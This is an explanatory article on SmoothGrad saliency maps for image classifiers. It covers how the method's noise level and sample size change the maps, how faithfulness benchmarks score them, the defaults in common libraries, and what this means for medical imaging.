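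The poor result for ordinary SmoothGrad probably has much to do with the signs of its values. A useless ranking should perform about as well as a random one, but the lowest-ranked tenth of SmoothGrad's pixels held nearly all the information. Those pixels have the most negative values, meaning that brightening them would lower the score, as with a dark crack in a fracture scan. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the plain gradient, which ranks pixels by its size and ignores its sign, made it slightly better than random. They report no result for SmoothGrad ranked by absolute value after averaging, which is how many people would display it. The benchmark is a good reason not to rank pixels by signed SmoothGrad values, but it doesn't settle whether smoothing itself helps.

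The success of squared SmoothGrad is more informative. For any set of gradients,

average of the squares = square of the average + variance

so squared SmoothGrad equals the square of ordinary SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the average gradient is small and the average square is much larger, which means that the variance dominates. Squared SmoothGrad is then mostly a map of where the gradient fluctuates. The fluctuation that ordinary SmoothGrad averages away therefore seems to carry information about where the important pixels are, even if its sign and size at any one point are unreliable.

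Papers define squared SmoothGrad differently, so a reader comparing them should check which definition each one uses. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the square of the average, which leaves out the variance. In the earlier example, at σ = 0.1, one pixel has a steady gradient of 1 and another adds only a ripple. The average of the squares is 1 for the steady pixel and 2 for the rippling one. The square of the average is 1 for the steady pixel and almost 0 for the rippling one, so the two definitions rank the pixels in opposite order.

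ROAR also has weaknesses that affect how much weight these scores deserve. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, so a new network can often recover scattered missing pixels from the ones around them, but not a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. The benchmark may therefore give maps higher scores for being compact as well as for being right. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels can also help the new network, for example if the hole is shaped like the bird. This help would make a good map look worse, so it can't explain squared SmoothGrad's success.

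Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they score is not the one that produced the maps. A large fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels were useful for the task, and they argue that the original network very likely used them too. That inference is reasonable for networks of the same design. But ROAR is safer for studying which parts of a photograph identify a bird than for finding out why one network misidentified it.

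### Predicting how the score will change

A test that stays with the original network asks whether the map predicts its behaviour. Yeh and colleagues introduced such a measure, called infidelity, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). The tester changes the image by a random amount I, uses the map φ to predict the change in the score, and compares the prediction with the real change:

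infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − (S(x) − S(x − I)) )² ]

The prediction I·φ multiplies each pixel's change by its score on the map and adds up the results. A lower infidelity is better.

Which map predicts the score change more accurately depends on the size of the change to the input. The earlier one-pixel score f(x) = x + 0.05·sin(40x) has a plain gradient of 3 at x = 0, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives 1. The table shows each map's typical prediction error (the square root of the infidelity) when the tester draws input changes from a Gaussian distribution.

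| Standard deviation of the changes | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.035 |

For tiny changes, the plain gradient is almost ten times as accurate. For changes ten times larger, SmoothGrad is about six times as accurate.

The second result follows from the design of the test. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the map with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares fit to the changes the tester has chosen. For Gaussian changes with standard deviation σ, that fit is the SmoothGrad map, for the reason given earlier. SmoothGrad therefore has to score best on this version of the test, just as the plain gradient has to score best on any test based on fidelity error. A supplier that reports low infidelity for its smoothed maps has shown very little unless it also explains why the changes used in the test matter to a clinician.

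The companion measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the image moves by no more than a distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In the ripple example at x = 0, changing the brightness by up to 0.079 changes the plain gradient by as much as 4, from 3 to −1. Over the same range, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.05 changes by at most about 0.54. But a blank map would have a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, so max-sensitivity is only informative alongside a measure such as infidelity.

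Yeh and colleagues show that sensitivity and infidelity are connected. If a map changes much more than the score does around an image, it must predict the score badly at some nearby point. They also prove that smoothing a map lowers its sensitivity and, under certain assumptions, its infidelity. This is compatible with the trade-off Ye and Farnia found, because they measured fidelity to the plain gradient, while Yeh and colleagues measured fidelity to the network's score. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between describing the model at one image and describing it over a neighbourhood.

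More recent literature still treats this as a choice. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with Grad-CAM and several other methods that explain a smoother substitute for the model, and says they use it to improve visual quality. Its own analysis uses the plain gradient, which involves no substitute. That is a sensible starting point for studying the deployed model, but the ripple example shows that a smoother substitute can also predict more accurately how the deployed model responds to larger changes.

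### When two models' maps grow alike

Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can make different models look more similar than they are. They computed SmoothGrad maps for an ordinary ResNet with 50, 100, 200, 500 and 800 noisy copies, and compared each with the plain gradient of a robust ResNet. Similarity rose steadily with the number of copies, reaching up to 1.4 times that between the two models' plain gradients. Such an increase would raise the earlier structural similarity of 0.239 to about 0.33. The trend also held for GoogLeNet and for two other measures of similarity.

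They think this could mislead users, because only one of the two networks resists small, damaging changes to the image. A user who sees similar maps might assume the networks reason in the same way.

But Ye and Farnia counted almost the same increase as a benefit. For their two networks trained on separate data, smoothing raised the structural similarity from 0.163 to 0.227, also a factor of 1.4. Whether the increase is good depends on whether the user wants to find what the models share or to tell them apart.

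The ripple example shows how both interpretations can be right. Suppose the ordinary model's score is x + 0.05·sin(40x) and the robust model's score is x, where x is brightness. With σ = 0.1, the ordinary model's SmoothGrad value is 1.00, the same as the robust model's plain gradient. This match reflects a real similarity, since both scores rise at the same overall rate. But raising the brightness from 0 to 0.039 increases the robust model's score by 0.039 and the ordinary model's by 0.089. The ripple makes the ordinary model easier to manipulate with small changes, and the smoothed map hides the ripple.

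The design of Bansal and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea of shared structure. They varied the number of copies, not the noise level, and extra copies only reduce sampling error. Random error makes related maps look less alike than they are, so reducing it should make them look more alike. Both networks had also learned from the same photographs and classified every test image correctly, so it would be surprising if they had nothing in common.

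They also found that guided backpropagation raised the average similarity to the robust model's gradient more than SmoothGrad did, to 0.377. Adebayo and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation maps barely change when the network's weights are random, so much of that resemblance probably comes from edges in the photograph. Some of SmoothGrad's resemblance could have the same source. Researchers could test this by applying SmoothGrad to a network trained on shuffled labels and comparing the result with the robust model's gradient. If smoothing raised the similarity just as much, the increase would have little to do with what the ordinary network had learned about the objects.

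Part of the similarity is probably real, but nobody has measured how much. A clinician shouldn't treat matching SmoothGrad maps as evidence that an updated model still works the same way.

### Debugging one model or studying a phenomenon

Ye and Farnia recommend high fidelity for debugging a model and high stability for learning about the world from it. This advice is broadly right, although "high fidelity" here means only staying close to the plain gradient.

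The plain gradient is the better starting point for a developer who wants to know what is peculiar to one network. It preserves differences between models that smoothing can remove, and it accurately predicts the effect of very small changes to the input. Both properties matter most when the developer is worried about deliberate tampering or wants to know why two nearly identical scans got different predictions. If the suspected fault is larger, such as a printed label in the corner of an X-ray, SmoothGrad may show it more clearly, but covering the label is a better test than either map.

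Comparing two versions of a model takes more care. Their plain gradient maps will differ even if the update changed nothing important, because retraining alone changes most of the top pixels. The developer needs to retrain the old version several times to see how much its maps vary, then check whether the new version's maps fall outside that range.

A medical researcher wants to learn about a disease, and the network is only a tool for doing so. Ye and Farnia mention a study that used saliency maps to find which region of the retina is related to anaemia, and Woerl and colleagues suggest using them to find signs of a patient's prognosis in tissue samples. A pattern that disappears when someone retrains the network is not a discovery about anaemia, which favours SmoothGrad over the plain gradient if only one network is available. A researcher who can train 30 networks should average their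 maps first, since that raised the signal-to-noise ratio more than fivefold, while smoothing integrated gradients raised it by 18 percent at best and sometimes lowered it.

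## How far the settings change the map

Anyone who uses SmoothGrad has to choose the noise level σ and the sample size n. Papers usually list the two together as hyperparameters, but they affect the map in different ways. SmoothGrad uses n noisy copies of the input to estimate the average map over every possible draw of the noise. That average depends on σ but not on n, which affects only how precise the estimate is.

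### Precision and target

For each pixel, the typical error of the estimate is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of that pixel's gradient across the noisy copies. A user can therefore choose n by deciding on a tolerance t, the typical error they are willing to accept:

n = (s/t)²

The two-pixel classifier, S = 2·x₁ + 6·max(0, x₂ − 0.5), shows how the two settings interact. The first pixel's gradient is 2 in every copy, so one copy is enough to estimate it. The table covers the second pixel at a brightness of 0.45.

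| Noise level σ | Target | Spread s | Copies for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 2.77 | 768 |
| 0.2 | 2.41 | 2.94 | 865 |

Using more copies at σ = 0.1 only brings the estimate closer to 1.85, so it can't reproduce the change in ranking between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. With about 940 copies, 95 percent of runs at σ = 0.1 would rank the first pixel higher, which is correct for that setting but wrong for σ = 0.2.

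The spread also grows with the noise level σ in this example, so a user who raises σ without adding copies gets a less precise map.

In practice, the user has to estimate s from a trial run. It is the square root of a pixel's VarGrad value, which Captum can compute. But the trial can't be too small. With σ = 0.1 and five copies, sometimes no copy crosses the threshold. All five gradients are then 0, so the estimated error is also 0, even though the score is off by 1.85. With 50 copies, this almost never happens.

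Another check needs no extra computing. The user splits the gradient maps from 100 noisy copies into two halves, averages each half, and compares the two averaged maps. If a spot that matters to the diagnosis appears in only one of them, n is too small.

In MONAI, a widely used library, the number of copies, n, affects the size of the scores as well as their precision. By default, MONAI divides the square root of the summed squared gradients by n. That root grows only as √n, so the scores shrink as 1/√n, and going from 25 copies to 100 halves them. The ranking of the pixels stays the same, but a hospital that flags every score above a fixed threshold would flag fewer pixels if it raised n to get a more precise map.

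### Fixing the random seed

Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes a map repeatable, but not more precise. In the two-pixel classifier with five copies, each copy contributes a gradient of either 0 or 6, so the second pixel's average can only be 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 or 6. The target at σ = 0.1 is 1.85, so the score is off by at least 0.55 whichever seed the supplier fixes, and rerunning the method with that seed repeats the same error.

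A fixed seed can also make an error look like a finding. If the software resets the seed before each scan, SmoothGrad adds the same noise to every scan. The maps for two scans of one patient, taken a month apart, could then show the same false spot, and a clinician might reasonably take the repetition as confirmation.

Fixing the seed still helps an auditor who needs to reproduce a map. But the SmoothGrad functions in Captum, MONAI, PAIR's library and DEEL's Xplique have no seed setting, so the user has to fix the seed elsewhere in the program. Captum's developers noted in a code comment that making the noise draw deterministic looks very difficult. Anyone who needs repeatable maps should generate the same map twice and compare the numbers.

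### Fifty copies against eight hundred

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of both settings on the 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks they had used to study robust models. To test the sample size, they compared a reference map of each photograph, made with their default of 50 copies, against maps made with 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies, keeping σ at 0.15. To test the noise level, they compared a reference map at σ = 0.2 against maps at 0.1 and 0.3.

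The table gives structural similarity values from the supplement by Bansal and colleagues, which shows the average results for the noise level only as a chart.

| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size, average | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sample size, least stable photograph | 0.21 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Noise level, least stable photograph | 0.12 | 0.14 | – | – |

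The sample-size results suggest that 50 copies are too few for an ordinary network if the user cares about individual pixels. They aren't evidence that n changes what the map explains. The 50-copy reference is the least precise of the five maps, and its error affects every comparison, so even a perfect map would have scored below 1 against it.

This is compatible with the 2017 observation that maps change little to the eye above 50 copies. On the ordinary ResNet's least stable photograph, the absolute differences between the 50-copy and 800-copy maps add up to about 2,687. That is an average of about 0.05 per pixel in a 224 by 224 map, on a scale where the strongest pixel is 1. For the robust ResNet, the average is about 0.01. A difference of 0.05 is hard to see in a heatmap, but it can easily change the ranking of pixels because most of them have low scores. Bansal and colleagues warn that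 this could cause problems in applications that need pixel-level precision.

Some of the measured change may come from how the maps were scaled. Each map was divided by its largest absolute value before being compared with another. Suppose extra noisy copies halve the score of one unusually bright pixel, which remains the brightest, and leave the other pixels' scores unchanged. After scaling, those other scores double, which can lower the structural similarity between the maps.

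The experiment probably understates how much two ordinary runs differ. Bansal and colleagues tested different random seeds for other methods but not for SmoothGrad. If each run draws fresh noise, two 50-copy maps typically differ from each other by about 37 percent more than a 50-copy map differs from an 800-copy one, because both 50-copy maps are imprecise.

Increasing the number of copies from 50 to 800 cuts the sampling error to a quarter. At the speeds Boggust and colleagues measured, 800 copies would take about seven seconds. That is acceptable for one scan, but maps for 100,000 scans would take more than a week on one processor.

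### What changing the noise level did

Maps for the least stable photographs were even less similar when the noise level changed. The average rank correlation between maps at different noise levels was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary network's average was at most 0.4.

The two tests aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that σ matters more than n. One multiplied the number of copies, n, by up to 16, and the other moved the noise level, σ, up or down by half. The noise-level test also used the default number of copies, which leaves noticeable sampling error in an ordinary network's map. Some of the difference between the maps at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 must therefore come from that error and not from the change of target.

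The robust networks give clearer evidence because 50 copies are nearly enough for them. On the photograph where the two ResNets differed most, the similarity across noise levels was 0.85 for the robust network and 0.23 for the ordinary one. The robust network's map changed fairly little, and that change is probably mostly a real change of target. For the ordinary network, repeating the comparison with 800 copies would help separate a change of target from sampling noise. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the ordinary ResNet's maps became noisier as σ rose, as expected from the two-pixel example when the number of copies is fixed.

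They write that σ should ideally not affect the map at all. That demand is more reasonable for n, because everyone who uses the same σ is estimating the same map, whatever n they choose. A network that responds differently to faint and strong changes in brightness ought to have different maps at different noise levels, and a method that hid this would be less informative. The practical worry is still justified, because a clinician who sees a map without its noise level doesn't know what size of brightness change it reflects.

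### Accuracy scores for single images

Two maps can differ in many pixels and be equally accurate, so Bansal and colleagues also scored every map in three ways:

- Localisation error measures how badly the map locates the main object, using outlines that people had drawn.
- Deletion blanks out pixels from the highest-ranked down and tracks the predicted probability of the class. A low score is better, because removing important pixels should make the probability collapse.
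- Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image first. A high score is better.

For each photograph, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores across sample sizes, then averaged both over all the photographs. In the table, the number after ± is the average standard deviation for a single photograph.

| Network | Localisation error | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
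| GoogLeNet | 0.27 ± 0.14 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.28 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| Robust ResNet | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |

For the ordinary ResNet, changing only the number of copies typically moved a photograph's localisation error by 43 percent of its average value. The other two scores moved by about 19 percent.

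A paper that reports only averages over a dataset would not show this. Suppose one photograph's error rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the user changes n, while another's falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Their average stays at 0.3. With 1,735 photographs whose scores move independently, averaging divides the variation by about 42, so the ResNet's 0.11 would shrink to less than 0.003. A researcher comparing methods can safely ignore a difference that small, but a patient has only one scan, so the error on it doesn't average out.

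### Comparison with other tunable methods

Bansal and colleagues ran similar tests on LIME, which chooses at random the patches it hides, and on two other methods that alter parts of the image and watch the prediction:

- The sliding patch, also called occlusion, moves a grey square across the image and records how much the predicted probability changes at each position.
- Meaningful perturbation searches, step by step, for the smallest area to blur that would destroy the prediction.

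| Method | Setting varied | Similarity, ResNet | Similarity, robust ResNet | Localisation error, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 50 copies against 100–800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| LIME | Random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful perturbation | Random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |
| Sliding patch | Width of 53 pixels against 52 and 54 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
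| Sliding patch | Width of 29 pixels against 5–53 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |

SmoothGrad did fairly well on the ordinary ResNet, where changing its sample size, n, altered the map less than changing the seed altered the maps from LIME or meaningful perturbation. On the ordinary GoogLeNet, its similarity was 0.64, below the 0.74 for meaningful perturbation. But the SmoothGrad figures cover only n, the less troublesome of its settings, while a large change in patch width alters the target. It would be fairer to compare patch width with SmoothGrad's σ.

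Choosing a patch width is a similar problem to choosing σ. Bansal and colleagues show this with a picture of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches up to 29 pixels wide produced blank maps, because hiding a small part of the ball barely affected the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches made the important region look bigger than the ball. The right width depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance. Users can at least tell from a blank map that something is wrong, but they get no such warning from an unsuitable σ.

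The localisation scores need some caution because they seem to be sensitive to very small changes in the maps. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.96, but moved the ResNet's localisation error by 0.12. Some of SmoothGrad's 0.11 may therefore reflect how the test measures location.

SmoothGrad is less sensitive to settings, but that doesn't make it more accurate. Its average insertion score on the ordinary ResNet was 0.20, compared with 0.62 for meaningful perturbation and 0.72 for LIME. The insertion test probably favours methods that select whole patches, since scattered pixels on a blank background don't look like any object.

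Bansal and colleagues also compared how much each setting moves the average score over the whole dataset, though not for SmoothGrad. For LIME, changing the number of patches moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For meaningful perturbation, changing the number of search steps moved it 74 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much. A new seed makes some maps better and others worse, so its effect largely cancels in the average, while a setting that pushes many maps in the same direction shifts the average. The seed can still matter for an individual image. LIME's seed moved the ResNet's localisation error by 0.16 on a typical photograph, about half the average error.

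The number of search steps in meaningful perturbation is harder to choose than n, the number of copies in SmoothGrad. Using more copies reliably improves a SmoothGrad map on average, so n is one of the easiest settings to choose in any of these methods. On a photograph of a studio couch, the ordinary ResNet's meaningful perturbation map had settled by step 209, became noisy at step 289, settled again by step 379 and was noisy again at step 449, so running the search for longer didn't reliably improve the map.

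### Defaults in current software

Like PAIR's library, InterpretDL and the R package innsight (documented in *SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad×Input*) set σ as a share of the input's range. The table compares their defaults with three of those given earlier. Its last column gives the sampling error each would produce, relative to 50 copies, for the same model, image and σ.

| Library | Default σ | Default n | Relative sampling error |
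|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 1.0 in input units | 5 | 3.2 |
| PAIR | 15% of the range | 25 | 1.4 |
| DEEL (Xplique) | 0.2 in input units | 50 | 1 |
| innsight | 10% of the range | 50 | 1 |
| InterpretDL | 10% of the range | 50 | 1 |

PnPXAI, another explanation library, makes 20 noisy copies by default, with a noise level of 0.1. *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, from tf-keras-vis, describes a single function for both methods. That function makes no noisy copies by default, so a user who sets only the noise level gets a plain gradient.

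The advice in the documentation doesn't always match the defaults. Xplique's developers recommend a σ of about 20 percent of the input range, which means 0.2 for pixels from 0 to 1 and 0.4 for pixels from −1 to 1. The default is 0.2 for both ranges, and the example code uses 0.15.

Setting σ as a share of the range avoids this mismatch for photographs, but it can go wrong for tables of data. The example code for innsight includes the iris dataset, which has four measurements in centimetres for each flower. For the first flower, these run from a petal width of 0.2 to a sepal length of 5.1. Ten percent of that range gives a σ of 0.49, so if the same noise applies to every measurement, about a third of the noisy copies have a negative petal width. A patient record that combines blood pressure with a small drug dose would have the same problem. Captum lets the user set a different noise level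 for each input, which helps if the program passes blood pressure and dose to the model as separate inputs.

Interpreto, a library for language models, adds the noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. An example in its documentation uses 50 copies and a noise level of 0.01. The 2017 advice, based on photographs, can't be used to judge whether 0.01 is a lot of noise or a little, because text has no brightness range.

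### The same σ in different units

The effect of Captum's default σ of 1.0 depends on the scale of the pixel values, and programs often change that scale by standardising ImageNet photographs before passing them to a network. They start with pixels from 0 to 1, subtract each colour's average (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue), and divide by its standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). The lowest possible value is then a red of (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12, and the highest is a blue of (1 − 0.406)/0.225 = 2.64. A σ of 1.0 is therefore 21 percent of the full range of about 4.76 units.

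| Pixel values | Range | σ = 1.0 (Captum) | σ = 0.2 (Xplique) | σ needed for 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 0.15 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Standardised | 4.76 | 21% | 4% | 0.71 |
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 0.4% | 0.08% | 38 |

On standardised photographs, Captum's default noise level is only just above the range recommended in 2017, and Xplique's is well below it. A hospital that changes how it prepares its images can therefore change what every map measures, even if it leaves the explanation software as it was.

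### Settings in recent papers

SmoothGrad settings vary as much between research papers as between software packages. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports 50 noisy copies and a σ equal to 10 percent of the normalised pixel range. Giving the noise as a share of the range makes the setting much easier to reproduce.

A medical example is harder to interpret. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) adapted SmoothGrad to a network that outlines brain lesions on MRI scans. They also used 50 copies, but set σ to 0.05 without giving a reason. They had standardised the scans, so this σ is a twentieth of one standard deviation in brightness. If the values in a scan span six to ten standard deviations, the noise is less than 1 percent of the range, compared with the 10 to 20 percent recommended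 for photographs.

With this low setting, the map shows how the network responds to very faint changes in the scan, and it is probably close to the plain gradient. A researcher may want that when a lesion differs only slightly from the tissue around it, so the setting isn't necessarily a mistake. But Spagnolo and colleagues don't give a reason for it, and a reader can't tell whether they meant to test such faint changes.

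The choice matters more than usual in this study because the researchers used the scores as measurements. For each region, they recorded the highest score on the map for one of the two types of MRI scan.

| Region | Median highest score |
|---|---|
| Lesion that the network found | 2.00 |
| False alarm | 1.63 |
| Lesion that the network missed | 1.20 |
| Region with no lesion and no alarm | 0.47 |

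Spagnolo and colleagues suggest that such differences could help identify the network's errors. A hospital might, for example, ask a radiologist to check any detected lesion that scores below 1.8, but that threshold would apply only to maps made at σ = 0.05. At another noise level, the scores for real lesions and false alarms could shift by different amounts, and the hospital would need to recalculate the threshold from scans with known lesions.

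## Whether good settings can be found, and what the search costs

To choose SmoothGrad's noise level σ, the user needs a measurable substitute for correctness, because no one has a set of scans with known correct saliency maps. A developer tuning an ordinary classifier can instead try several settings and keep the one that predicts best on images with known labels. The sample size n is easier to choose than σ, since the user only has to decide how much random error to accept.

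In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which measures to use.

### Choosing by eye

The simplest approach is to make maps of a few images at several noise levels and keep the level that looks best. Smilkov and colleagues did this in 2017, and researchers still do. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* recommends a σ between 5 and 20 percent of the pixel range, based on comparing pictures and on the 2017 advice. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says its settings were chosen by looking at representative examples, not by optimising a measure.

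A person choosing by eye tends to pick the map that matches their expectations. If a network relies partly on a printed marker, like the chest X-ray models described earlier, the map may be brightest over the marker at one noise level and over the lung at another. A radiologist will probably keep the second setting, which hides a fault in the model. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn of this temptation. They also prove that squared SmoothGrad can give contradictory explanations when σ changes, so a user who wants a particular answer may find a setting that produces it.

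Dembinsky and colleagues explain why a map's plausibility is a poor guide to its accuracy. A plausible map may correctly describe a sound model or wrongly describe a flawed one. An implausible map may wrongly describe a sound model or correctly describe a flawed one. Judging by plausibility leads to the right conclusion only in the first of these four cases. Inspection can still catch a blank map or a software bug, but it can't show a developer which of two reasonable-looking maps describes the model more accurately.

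### Maximising a score

Software can run the search without anyone looking at the maps. *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) describes a system called AutoXAI that works in a loop:

1. The user states which properties of an explanation matter, and the system picks suitable explanation methods and measures.
2. An optimiser proposes settings for one method.
3. The method produces explanations with those settings.
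4. The system scores the explanations on each measure and combines the scores, and the optimiser proposes new settings.

*PnPXAI* (2025) tunes settings in a similar way and leaves out any criterion that needs human judgement. *o-MEGA* (2025), a search tool for explaining how a language model matches social media posts to claims, includes measures of plausibility, so the search again optimizes partly for what people expect.

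The settings this kind of search finds can only be as good as the measure used to compare them. Infidelity, described earlier, compares the change in class score that a map predicts with the change that occurs. The table shows infidelity for the one-pixel score with ripples, f(x) = x + 0.05·sin(40x), at x = 0. Each entry is the typical prediction error with unlimited noisy copies, and each column uses random test changes of a different size.

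| Map | Test changes of 0.02 | Test changes of 0.05 | Test changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.013 | 0.092 | 0.203 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.068 | 0.149 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

In every column, the best σ equals the size of the test changes, for the reason given earlier. The search therefore returns whatever size the tester chose, and if the tester had no reason for choosing it, the user has no reason to use that σ.

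Other measures avoid this circularity but give conflicting results. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) scored plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps for a ResNet-50 on up to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four measures on which higher is better.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, pixels ranked by absolute value | 0.021 | 0.165 |
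| Insertion minus deletion, positive values only | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Share of the positive values that falls on the object | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Sensitivity-n | −0.004 | −0.001 |

Sensitivity-n tests whether the saliency values of a random group of pixels predict how much removing those pixels changes the class score. Both methods scored about zero, within the margin of error. A developer would therefore report an eightfold improvement from SmoothGrad using the first measure, but no difference using Sensitivity-n.

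*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) examined how the settings of another saliency method affect several measures. Looking at each measure separately is more informative than combining them into one total, where a gain on one can mask a loss on another. But the measures often have settings of their own. Sarpong and Commey report evidence that popular faithfulness measures agree only weakly and that some depend strongly on settings their inventors did not document.

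Tuning σ to improve a localisation score, which measures how well a map highlights the object, is especially risky. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that blurring a finished integrated-gradients map improved localisation more than SmoothGrad did, with much less computation. Blurring adds no information about the model, so a σ that raises the localisation score may only be making the map tidier.

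### Looking for a steady range

A user might instead compute maps at a series of noise levels and look for a range over which they barely change. Within that range, a small mistake in σ would do little harm. Using the same random draws at every level, scaled to each σ, makes it easier to separate the effect of σ from sampling error.

The two-pixel classifier, S = 2·x₁ + 6·max(0, x₂ − 0.5), shows what can go wrong. The first pixel's value is always 2. The second pixel, at a brightness of 0.45, has these long-run values:

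| σ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pixel | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 2.41 | 2.70 | 2.85 |

The map is stable at very low noise, where the first pixel ranks higher, and fairly stable at very high noise, where the second does. Stability is therefore no reason to prefer either ranking, and the map is still changing at the recommended noise levels, which lie in between. Stability is more useful as a check after a user has chosen σ for some other reason. If maps at neighbouring settings differ, that is a reason not to rely on their details.

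Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a more principled rule for squared SmoothGrad. It picks the σ that maximises

σ^(5/2) · (average squared gradient at noise level σ)

They derive this by treating squared SmoothGrad as a filter that favours a band of frequencies. The maximum occurs where that band best matches the variation in the model. A developer can apply the rule to a whole dataset, one image or one pixel. They stress that "optimal" here means extracting the most information, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

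The rule also assumes that a peak exists. If a pixel raises the score at the same rate everywhere, its average squared gradient doesn't depend on σ, so the product grows with σ and the rule picks the highest noise level on the list. The other proposal, SpectralLens, combines maps from many noise levels instead of using one, but someone still has to decide which levels to include and how much weight to give each.

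### Planting a cue

A developer can get closer to a known answer by building one into the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers insert an artificial shortcut into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether saliency methods rank it near the top. A version for X-rays could work as follows:

1. Add a mark of 8 by 8 pixels, at random positions, to most of the training scans that show the disease, and train a network on them.
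2. Remove the mark from some test scans and confirm that the predictions change.
3. Make maps of marked scans at each noise level, and count how many of the 64 highest-ranked pixels fall inside the mark.
4. Choose σ using half of the test scans, and confirm the result on the other half.

If the pixels of a 224-by-224 scan were ranked at random, fewer than one in ten maps would have any of their top 64 pixels on the mark, so a success is easy to recognise. Unlike the other targets, this one can show that the maps made at a given noise level are wrong about something the model demonstrably uses.

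But the result may not carry over to real disease. The σ that best reveals a sharp white square could work poorly on a faint, diffuse shadow. The hospital will also use a different network from the one that learned the mark. Sarpong and Commey note that the planted cue has to match the fault the developer is looking for, so it makes sense to plant several, such as a printed letter, a faint patch and a change in texture.

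### AdaptGrad

Some researchers try to avoid the search by calculating the noise level from a rule. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that pixel values have a valid range. SmoothGrad adds equally strong noise to every pixel, so a nearly white pixel often becomes brighter than white, a value that no real photograph contains.

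One test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 noisy copies of each and noise of 20 percent of the range. Every photograph had some out-of-range values, and about 12.6 percent of all noisy pixel values were out of range. Using more copies doesn't reduce this share.

Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = (distance from xᵢ to the nearer end of the range) / z, where z = √2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2)

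Here erfinv is the inverse error function, and c is a confidence level. At the recommended c = 0.95, z is about 2.24. The table shows the noise for pixels with values from 0 to 1.

| Pixel brightness | SmoothGrad at 20% | AdaptGrad, c = 0.95 | AdaptGrad, c = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.144 |

Assuming evenly spread brightness values, Zhou and colleagues calculate that AdaptGrad would push an expected 1.4 percent of values out of range, compared with 16 percent for SmoothGrad. Part of the difference comes from AdaptGrad's lower average noise of about 0.11. But SmoothGrad at that noise level would still push about 9 percent of values out of range, so adjusting the noise to each pixel also helps.

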